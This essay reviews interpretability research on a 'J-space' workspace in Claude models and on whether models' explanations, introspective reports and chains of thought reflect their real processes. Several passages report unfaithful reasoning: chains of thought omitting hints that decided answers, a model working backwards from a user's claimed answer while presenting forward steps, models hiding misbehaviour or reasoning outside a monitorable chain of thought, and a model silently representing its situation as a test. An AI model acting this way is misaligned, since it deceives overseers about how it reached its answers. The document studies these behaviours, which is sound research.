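J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(this layer, position t), for all t′ ≥ t

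readout = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here "norm" rescales the list, W is the model's own table for converting activations into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1.

The averaging separates what the model is generally able to output from what it is about to output in a particular text. In an invented example, slightly strengthening a pattern of activity raises the score for "France" by 0.3 in each of ten texts. One of the texts asks for a capital city, and there the same change also raises the score for "Paris" by 2. Someone who examined only that text would think the pattern meant "Paris". Over all ten texts, however, the average effect is 0.3 for "France" and 0.2 for "Paris". With a thousand texts, effects that depend on a single context change the average even less.

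The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, a pattern of numbers that disposes the model to output that token. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *a global workspace in language models* points out that it is not a vector space, despite its name. The sum of two such combinations may need too many directions to qualify. The J-space part of the activation never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance, so most of what changes inside the model from one moment to the next lies outside the J-space.

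Researchers can also use the directions to alter an activation. To swap two concepts, they measure how much of each concept's direction is present, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. An activation with 5 units of "Spanish" and 1 of "French" would then have 1 unit of "Spanish" and 5 of "French".

### Report, control and unwritten reasoning

The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so we would expect them to affect what the model reports. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about to name a sport it had thought of, "Soccer" was prominent in the readout, and swapping it for "Rugby" changed the answer to rugby. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a harder test, which was whether other representations of the same concept would work as well. They recorded the model's activity as it was about to talk about a concept, and split it into the part inside the J-space,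 typically 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. They then used each part for swaps of equal strength. Swapping the J-space parts brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent for the remainders.

The contents of the J-space also respond to instructions. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, "orange" appeared in the readout. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. The model wrote only the sentence. Hagendorff and colleagues had attributed every answer given without written reasoning to a System 1 process, but here the model worked through a calculation in a form it could have reported.

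Gurnee and colleagues tested whether such intermediate results affect the answer, using 50 questions with a hidden step. One was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which requires the model to identify an animal that neither the prompt nor the answer names. "Spider" appeared in the readout, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across the 50 questions, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new intermediate result on 54 per cent of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and on 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

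The model seems to have used the intermediate before it had computed the answer. Swapping the intermediates took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. If the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8", so that swapping the intermediates changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same layers.

Planning can also pass through the J-space. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the readout showed "fight", and the model wrote a second line ending in "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model ended the line with "the morning light", so the swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

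The model can also use the same content for several purposes. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. Across 16 such questions involving countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101.

### The same information with and without the J-space

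Two further experiments compare tasks that need the same information. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues used eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. In one, they exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space and gave the model four sorts of task:

- When they asked which language the passage was in, the model said French instead of Spanish.
- When they asked for something that depended on the language, its answers changed accordingly. A famous author became Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and "hello" became "Bonjour" instead of "Hola".
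- When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.
- When they inserted a French sentence and asked whether the passage changed language, it still said yes.

The other passages gave similar results. The name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks, but the swap shows that "Spanish" did not guide the choice of words when the model was writing Spanish. A concept can therefore be present in the J-space without contributing to what the model is doing. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* describes the model as having two routes for using the same fact, and compares the one that supports report and flexible reasoning to Block's access consciousness.

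The second experiment used eleven passages with line breaks at a regular width. To continue such a passage, the model has to keep track of how many characters there are in a line. For one passage, the researchers replaced any count in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties:

| Task | Numbers in the readout | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | The same |
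| Say how many characters there are | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

Numbers appeared in the J-space most often in the last task, where the model needed the count for a further step but never wrote a number. The count entered the J-space only when a question required it.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this to blindsight, since the count affects where the model breaks a line without being in a form the model can report. But unlike a blindsight patient, who cannot become conscious of the unseen stimulus when asked about it, the model could state the count as soon as a question called for it. In this respect the count is more like the philosophical thoughts in Burge's example, which the thinker could bring to consciousness at any moment. So its absence from the J-space while the model was continuing the passage doesn't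 show that it was inaccessible in principle.

### Removing the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested what depends on the J-space more generally. They removed the ten most active directions at every position, over a narrow, medium or wide range of layers. They left in place the directions for words the model was already likely to write next, to disrupt its reasoning rather than its choice of words. When they removed directions over the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. Predictions of ordinary text changed much less.

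They then tested the model on 14 tasks. Even the strongest intervention barely affected its ability to judge the sentiment of a text, find the odd one out, judge whether a sentence is acceptable, extract an answer from a passage or answer multiple-choice exam questions. But the model did much worse at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, translating, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions. On these tasks, Sonnet 4.5 performed well below an intact Haiku 4.5.

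Without the J-space, Claude's impairment was less uniform than Anthropic implied when it wrote, in a summary for general readers, that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Claude did much better on mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing the steps down reduced the need to hold them in the J-space. If so, how much the same problem depends on the J-space can vary with where the model keeps its intermediate results.

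Tasks that involve recalling facts also fall on both sides of the division. Multiple-choice exams and trivia questions both draw on stored knowledge, but only the trivia scores fell sharply. Perhaps the trivia questions more often required the model to work out what they were about, or perhaps it is easier to recognise an answer than to produce one. Either way, knowing whether a task depended on the J-space isn't enough to tell us whether the model retrieved its answer.

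Removing part of the J-space also made the models' descriptions of their own experience more detached and mechanical, and it had the same effect on their descriptions of an imaginary person's experience of opening a letter. The intervention affects how models write about experience in general, so the change in their self-descriptions is not evidence that they had an experience and lost it.

### Could independence from the J-space define automatic processing?

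Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define automatic processing in a language model as processing that does not need the J-space. They add that this definition would only partly match human automaticity, and that it isn't always obvious beforehand which tasks will need the J-space. Like defining Type 2 processing by its use of working memory, this definition lets researchers test a process by interfering with it.

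However, this definition covers only what a process can do without. At least four tasks that the study classes as automatic seem to require different things. Continuing a Spanish passage requires choosing words that fit the ones before, and noticing a French sentence requires detecting a difference between parts of a text. Recalling a fact in one step requires retrieving something learned in training, and breaking a line at the right place requires keeping track of a number. If all four are independent of the J-space, that independence gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 between any two of them.

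The experiments also don't show how the model performs any one of these tasks. It could detect the French sentence by comparing each sentence's language with that of the one before, or by registering that French words are unlikely after Spanish ones. Overwriting "Spanish" in the J-space would have no effect in either case.

Tasks that do need the J-space are just as varied, and include arithmetic, planning a rhyme and naming a language. Even a successful swap shows only that the answer depended on an intermediate concept, not what the model did with that concept. When "ant" replaces "spider" and the answer becomes 6, the model might have retrieved a stored fact about ants or applied a general rule that insects have six legs.

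Access may change while the process stays the same. A single mechanism might count the characters in all three versions of the line-length task, and the model might copy the total into the J-space only when a question requires it. Similarly, adding a line of code to display the 60 and the 42 wouldn't change how the program multiplies 17 by 6. The experiment doesn't rule out a separate method of counting for explicit questions, but its results can be explained without one. Even when the total is accessible, the counting steps may not be.

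### What the lens can miss

The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", a term for hostile instructions hidden in a text, appears as two words, and a concept with no convenient name might not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore regard the J-space as an approximation of whatever workspace the model has. A process that seems independent of the J-space might depend on contents that the lens can't identify.

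For example, swaps with number words often failed, and the directions for those words were only weakly active before the swaps. These results do not show whether the model calculates with small numbers outside its workspace or represents them in the workspace in a form that does not match the words "two" or "three". In the second case, the calculation would only appear to be independent of the workspace.

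The readout is also only a list of words, so it doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together because the model was drawing an inference or because the words are associated. Some readouts make no sense to human readers. The lens reveals little in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this is because nothing there is reportable or because the lens can't detect it. They also don't know what causes a content to enter the J-space.

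In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the lens is best at finding what they call coherent features. Roughly, a small change along the direction of a coherent feature has a large effect on later processing, and the effect is similar across contexts. This explains earlier findings about the lens without assuming a workspace, and Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether coherent features must belong to one.

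### How similar is it to the brain's workspace?

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark, but point out several differences from the brain. One concerns ignition. In a first draft of their commentary, they objected that nobody had shown that contents enter the J-space in an all-or-nothing way. Gurnee and colleagues have since reported an experiment in which they blended the model's input codes for two countries in varying proportions and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, activity changed gradually with the proportions. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, where the J-space begins to have meaningful contents, activity switched sharply from one country to the other.

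The switch resembles ignition, but it occurred in the model's activity as a whole and developed only somewhat faster in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the switch is like the sharp competition in the brain.

Capacity is harder to compare. About 25 J-space directions are typically active at once, whereas human working memory is usually estimated to hold three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that 25 is too high, because several words can describe one thing. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the readout at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, almost the whole category appeared, including words the model had not yet read. It seems to have been representing the category rather than remembering dozens of separate words. The model could hold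 two concepts at once, but had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept.

The largest difference may be recurrence. In the brain, signals travel back and forth in loops, which can keep a thought active for as long as needed. In a standard language model, information passes through the layers only once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache say the model might partly compensate by using successive layers for successive steps of a calculation and by reading back the words it has written.

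They also suggested giving the model tests of consciousness that researchers use with people. In one, the model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was told to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early J-space layers barely affected its ability to name France when asked for the implied country, but when asked for a different country, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. The model needed the representation to hold back the obvious answer but not to give it, which fits the idea that the workspace is for controlled rather than routine responses.

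Anthropic published Dehaene and Naccache's commentary with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one of those two, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning, and they think the evidence for this is strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what effects it has. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace of the kind global workspace theory describes, connecting specialised modules.

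Butlin and colleagues find the evidence for a unified stream suggestive but inconclusive. The contents of the J-space influence many parts of the model, but a method that searches for influential directions should find such contents even if each worked through a separate mechanism. They also note that a language model may not contain separate modules for a workspace to connect. If the representations are accessible for several unrelated reasons, then even "accessible" may not refer to a single kind of processing in these models.

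### Replications on other models

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, wrote the third commentary and tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory. The replication gave weak positive results for report and moderate ones for control by instruction. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because the replication contained mistakes or the model was less capable.

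The result was more awkward for questions with a hidden step, because swapping the final answer in Qwen worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suggests that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations may be so closely related that changing one partly changes the other. If so, a successful swap would not show that the model had reasoned from one to the other. The evidence from Claude is better on this point because swapping intermediates took effect at earlier layers.

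In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) ran a larger set of experiments on the same Qwen model. Swapping a hidden intermediate succeeded 52 per cent of the time, slightly below the range for Claude. Swapping one concept across many questions succeeded 42 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the original study. But when they injected a new concept into Qwen's activity, the model could not report it, whereas Claude usually could. In some models, a concept may therefore be available for reasoning but not for report.

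Wang and Reid also tested two smaller models, Ouro and Huginn, that pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so have a kind of recurrence. Both had reportable contents that affected their answers, though the researchers had to intervene differently in each. In Ouro, changing one of these contents in a single loop often had little lasting effect because later loops reconstructed the original. Recurrence changed how the contents persisted, but such contents also arose without it in the standard Qwen model.

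Wang and Reid warn that the lens cannot distinguish content the model does not hold from content it holds but is not using, because the method relies on effects on the output. This can't be true of all unused content, because in Claude "orange" was readable while the model copied a sentence about a painting, and "Spanish" was readable when it made no difference to the next word. But the lens could well miss content stored in a form that seldom affects what the model says, so an empty readout is weak evidence that the content is absent.

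Nanda distinguishes finding the variables in a model's computation from finding the algorithm that computes them, and says the lens does the first. But variables can help narrow down the algorithm. Wang and Reid asked Ouro and Huginn which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the lira, and "Italy" became more prominent in its J-space from loop to loop while "euro" eventually faded. Huginn answered the euro, and "Italy" hardly appeared in its J-space. Wang and Reid concluded that Huginn had followed the association between 2002 and currency without identifying the country. Neither model wrote out any steps, so the evidence for this difference came from the contents of the J-space and Huginn's mistake.

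## What evidence does show which process produced a model's answer?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, correctly answers 95 when asked to add 36 and 59. It might have retrieved a stored sum, used the method that schools teach, or done something else, and the answer alone doesn't show which. The model can explain its method afterwards, or write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers can also study how it behaves on other problems, or alter its internal states and see what changes. These four kinds of evidence have different uses, and for this sum two of them conflict.

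### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Haiku reached 95. They trained a more readable stand-in for the model, which approximates part of its internal activity with 30 million "features", patterns that often correspond to a concept people can recognise. They then followed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. Two pathways ran in parallel:

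- One estimated the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5, much as people look up 6 + 9 in a memorised addition table.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method: it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. But when they traced how it produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before, so Haiku had not used the method it described.

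Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each ability. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to do sums because training adjusted its weights in whatever way made its answers more accurate, and nothing forced its explanations to match the method it used.

Haiku's explanation was false as a whole, but it included one true statement about the process, since the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. The explanation left out the model's estimate of the sum's size, which took the place of the carrying step used in the schoolbook method.

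### Do models know more about themselves than outsiders do?

Haiku's explanation fails the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people's reports, because any outsider who learned to add at school could have guessed it. Other studies have compared models with outsiders more systematically.

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues gave models further training, called fine-tuning, to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on records of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. Llama seemed to have information about itself that the records did not contain.

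That information need not have been about a process. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could make such predictions by simulating its own response. A person can similarly predict what they would order by imagining the menu and noticing which dish appeals to them. The prediction may well be right, but it doesn't show why that dish appeals.

In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues came closer to testing reports about a process. They fine-tuned models to make decisions using randomly generated weights for each feature of the options. The models then reported these weights accurately. Because the weights were random, an outsider could not have guessed them from common sense. This is some of the best evidence that a model can correctly describe what drives its decisions. However, as Singh and colleagues note, the models may have been reporting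 stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing their decisions as they made them. The weights also don't show which algorithm a model used. It could multiply each feature by its weight and add the results, or compare the options one feature at a time, starting with the most important, and often choose the same option either way.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) shows how a model can acquire accurate self-knowledge without being trained to report it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 500 questions so that arbitrary words came first or second in its replies. The model could then often predict the word it had learned to produce when asked "What will my first word likely be?", which was not in the training data. The researchers suggest that the model learned to treat the trained reply as the answer to questions about that reply. This would make the prediction accurate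 without any inspection of internal states.

Training can also make self-descriptions follow changes in behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour, using a fixed set of explanations as the target. The models' behaviour drifted during training, and their explanations came to fit the new behaviour better than they fitted the targets.

In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues asked language models about grammar. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can compare its stated judgement of a sentence with that probability. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the models' judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. If one of these models calls "She seems sleeping" ungrammatical, it may be right about English, but its judgement gives no special evidence of what happened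 inside it.

The successful self-descriptions were about different things from the failed ones. *Position* (2026) sorts self-descriptions by whether they are about a model's internal mechanisms, its behaviour, its uncertainty or its weights. Binder's models described their behaviour, and Plunkett's described how each feature influenced their choices. Haiku failed at describing a mechanism, and identifying a process requires that kind of description.

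### Detecting an altered state

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested access to internal states more directly in 2025. Lindsey told Claude that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its mind, and on some trials added a pattern of activity that represents a concept. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it very rarely reported an injection when there was none.

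*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes this work, counts a model's report about its own state as introspective awareness only if the report is accurate and depends on that state, and if the model registered the state internally before putting it into words. Accuracy alone is not enough because a model that calls itself a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is right but may only be repeating what it learned in training. The experiments showed that models can produce reports that meet all these criteria, but not consistently.

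Singh and colleagues doubt that such reports are specifically about internal states. Every trial in which an injection altered the model's activity was also unusual, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would have scored just as well. They therefore added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without altering its internal activity.

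Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both reproduced Claude's pattern on the original test. But when they could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they often called the obsession trials injections too. When the researchers offered manipulation of the text as a third answer, Llama performed close to chance and chose "injection" far too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original test is not enough to show introspection, which is weaker than saying that the models have none. (They could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey had used.)

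Singh and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. In an earlier study, models predicted how strongly they would favour a fact learned in training, such as that Paris is the capital of France, over a false statement in the prompt, such as that the capital is Rome. There were three possible answers. On one version of the task, Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48 per cent. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers that used only the model's initial codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". These were right 50 per cent of the time for Llama and 57 per cent for Gemma. The models may have relied on something as simple as how common the names are, rather than on their own beliefs.

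Even a model that passed all these tests might not be monitoring itself. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever total activity passes a threshold. The rule would be reliable and respond directly to the internal state, but it would not represent that state as the model's own. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) likewise holds that accuracy is often not enough to establish introspection, and looks for evidence that the behaviour and the report share a cause.

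A model's explanation can be useful when it is specific, hard to guess and possible to check. So far, such explanations have been better evidence of what a model will do, or which features influence its output, than of how it gets from a question to an answer.

### Does the written reasoning match?

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the text might be part of the process that produces the answer rather than a later account of it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether the chain of thought mentions known influences on the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had presumably caused the switch. In these cases,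 Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of its chains of thought, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

The test shows that a chain of thought can leave out something that decided the answer, but not that the rest of the text is false. A model could work through the options as written and still have its final choice decided by the hint. Mentioning the hint also doesn't show that the other steps affected the answer.

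Lindsey and colleagues found a more serious mismatch between Haiku's written reasoning and its internal process. They gave the model a calculation it could not do on its own, along with an answer the user claimed to have worked out by hand. The model's written steps went from the problem to the answer, but internally it started from the user's answer and worked backwards to find an intermediate value that would lead to it.

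Whether a model's written reasoning is part of the process that produces its answer depends on the task. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* and report that written steps help produce the answer when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without them. On easier problems, the steps may play no part in producing the answer. Training can also make the text more or less faithful to the process. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to keep misbehaving without mentioning it in the text.

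A follow-up from October 2026 by Bürger and colleagues limits this more hopeful result. According to Richardson and colleagues, it shows that a model's chain of thought can omit some of the factors that influence the answer, even when the model needs that chain of thought to solve the problem.

Newer models also need fewer written steps, so a short or missing chain of thought is becoming weaker evidence that a model did little reasoning. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into the chain of thought. He adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

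Researchers can test whether a written step affects a model's answer by changing that step. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 6 and writes that 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42. A researcher changes the 42 to 52 and lets the model continue. If it answers 112, it used the written number. If it still answers 102, it either corrected the mistake or didn't need the step.

### Errors and new problems

Behaviour can distinguish between methods that fail in different places. Take Haiku's two pathways and the schoolbook method. Someone who forgets to carry will say that 36 + 59 is 85, but has nothing to forget in 32 + 45, where no digit needs carrying. A system that combines a rough estimate with a last digit could make a mistake of ten on either problem. If its estimate for 32 + 45 were too low by more than five, the nearest number ending in 7 would be 67 instead of 77. A model that made such errors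 equally often with and without carrying would probably not be using the schoolbook method, whatever it said about itself. (This is an illustration. Haiku got the sum right, and a single right answer contains no errors to study.)

Testing a model on new versions of a problem can reveal that it memorised the original answer. In false-belief tasks, psychologists tell a child that someone put an object in one place and that it was moved while the person was away, then ask where the person will look for it. Michal Kosinski found in 2023 that GPT-3 did about as well on these tasks as nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories that still required the same understanding, and the model did much worse. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, note that the original tasks had almost certainly been in GPT-3's training data.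 Doing well despite such changes is better evidence that a model uses a general method, but Millière and Buckner add that psychologists chose these tasks to study human minds. A model might therefore pass even the new versions by a method no child would use.

Changing something that should affect a model's answer can be as informative as changing something that shouldn't. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices better than models designed for specific tasks, including on tasks outside its training. But Richardson and colleagues recount that when other researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading, Centaur often still made humanlike choices. People could not have known what to do without the instructions, so Centaur must often have based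 its answers on something other than the instructions.

Generalisation is also evidence about how Haiku adds. The feature that combines a 6 with a 9 was active in tables of costs, astronomical records and academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the model could find the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 59, and it correctly predicted 1995. The reference does not look like an addition problem, so memorised answers to questions like "What is 36 + 59?" would not have helped.

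Behaviour cannot distinguish between two methods that give the same answer to every question. To test whether people are using rules or memory, artificial-grammar researchers have to find strings for which the two would give different answers, and for some pairs of methods there may be no such strings.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Small networks trained on modular addition provide an example. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied small transformers that had learned to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks gave the right answers, but they did not all seem to calculate them in the same way.

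Both algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock the numbers are 30 degrees apart, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, the position of 2.

The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 9 and 5, this point lies in the direction of 210 degrees. For 1 and 1, which also make 2, it lies at 30 degrees, on the opposite side. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on this line through the centre, and each of the other answers has its own line, like the cuts across a pizza. The network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on.

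The midpoint can be close to the centre, where all the lines meet. On a circle with a radius of 1, the distances for four pairs that make 2 are:

| Sum | Angle between the numbers | Distance of the midpoint from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 0 + 2 | 60° | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 120° | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 180° | 0.00 |

Since 10 and 4 are directly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which doesn't indicate any line. A single circle therefore can't give the answer to 10 + 4. The networks solved this problem by using several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on each, so that two numbers opposite each other on one circle were usually closer together on another.

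The difference shows in how strongly one circle supports a possible answer *c* to *a* + *b*. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the support is roughly:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both are highest when *c* is the correct answer, but only the second depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. The factor in front is the distance in the last column of the table, so a Pizza network favors its answer less strongly when the numbers are far apart on its circles.

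Zhong and colleagues used this dependence, together with other measurements of the networks' internal workings, to distinguish the algorithms. Which one they found depended partly on attention, the mechanism transformers normally use to set how much each part of the input influences another. Networks with ordinary attention tended towards the Clock, and networks with fixed, uniform attention towards the Pizza. Nobody could have discovered this from the final answers alone, and the networks could not describe their methods.

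### When do two networks use the same process?

Later work questioned whether these were two different processes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by Gavin McCracken and colleagues, argues that the different solutions are versions of one algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

Under the exact theorem, a number can be identified by combining its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, only 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Neither remainder is enough alone. This doesn't work exactly with 59 numbers, because 59 is prime and can't be split into smaller factors. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks do something similar with approximate groups. Each neuron responds to numbers that are close together on one of the circles. No single circle identifies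 the answer precisely, but the network combines several, and only one number fits them all well.

At this level of description, a Clock network and a Pizza network do the same thing. They put the numbers on several circles, get a rough answer from each, and combine the rough answers. At a finer level, the Clock network adds angles and the Pizza network finds midpoints. Another 2025 paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, by Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, disputes even this finer difference. It studies whole groups of neurons and argues that networks with ordinary and uniform attention have equivalent representations. If that is right, the original contrast came partly from studying the components too much in isolation.

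Neither side in the first of these arguments has to be mistaken. A researcher who wants to predict when a network will be unsure needs to know whether the difference between the numbers matters, while one who wants to know what networks in general learn from this task may do better to ignore it. Whether the networks used the same process can't be settled until someone specifies how much detail counts, just as the accessibility of mental multiplication depends on how finely its steps are divided.

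The same difficulty arises with addition in language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and concluded that they represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add by a version of the Clock algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues described Haiku as using a rough estimate and a lookup table. The models may differ, or the two descriptions could be closer than they seem, because a position on a helix has both a height, which could represent a number's approximate size, and an angle, which could represent its last digit. To find out, someone would have to apply both methods to one model.

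### What interventions can establish

Interventions are the best of the four kinds of evidence for deciding whether an internal state helped to produce an answer. Millière and Buckner compare them with probing, in which researchers train a separate classifier to read some piece of information from a network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, if someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. An intervention changes the information in the network to test whether it affects the answer.

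Lindsey and colleagues made such a change to the *Polymer* reference, replacing the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as we would expect if the feature supplies the last digit, since 9 and 9 make 18. If the model had simply memorised the reference, we would have no reason to expect the year to change in that way.

Experiments by Lindsey and colleagues also show that an answer can have more than one source. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku first identified Texas and then its capital, Austin. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. But the model also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which looks more like an association than an inference. The researchers found parallel pathways in almost every prompt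 they studied. It may be a mistake to ask whether inference or association produced such an answer, because the model used both.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The accounts they published are among the successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. They traced the pathways in the stand-in, which doesn't reproduce the model perfectly, so each account was a hypothesis until they tested it on the model itself.

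An account can also look convincing when there is nothing to find. Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses, because their standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods, including some that use interventions, can similarly yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. The *Polymer* result meets this standard fairly well, because it was a specific new digit that the rival explanation did not predict.

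Complete explanations exist for small systems. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes how researchers fully verified the workings of a small transformer that adds whole numbers. They then put it inside a larger network and trained that network to add and subtract. The larger network reused much of the addition mechanism for both tasks.

Nobody has fully reverse-engineered a large language model, and two of the leading teams have made it less of a priority. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems whose solutions would be directly useful. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and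 describing how the parts interact, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels.

One of the newer methods turns a model's internal activity into prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words, and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description has preserved. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions showed that the model was representing its situation as a test when its output did not mention this. Such descriptions can show what a model is representing, but, like Haiku's account of its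 sum, they can contain accurate information and still explain the model's decision wrongly, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns.

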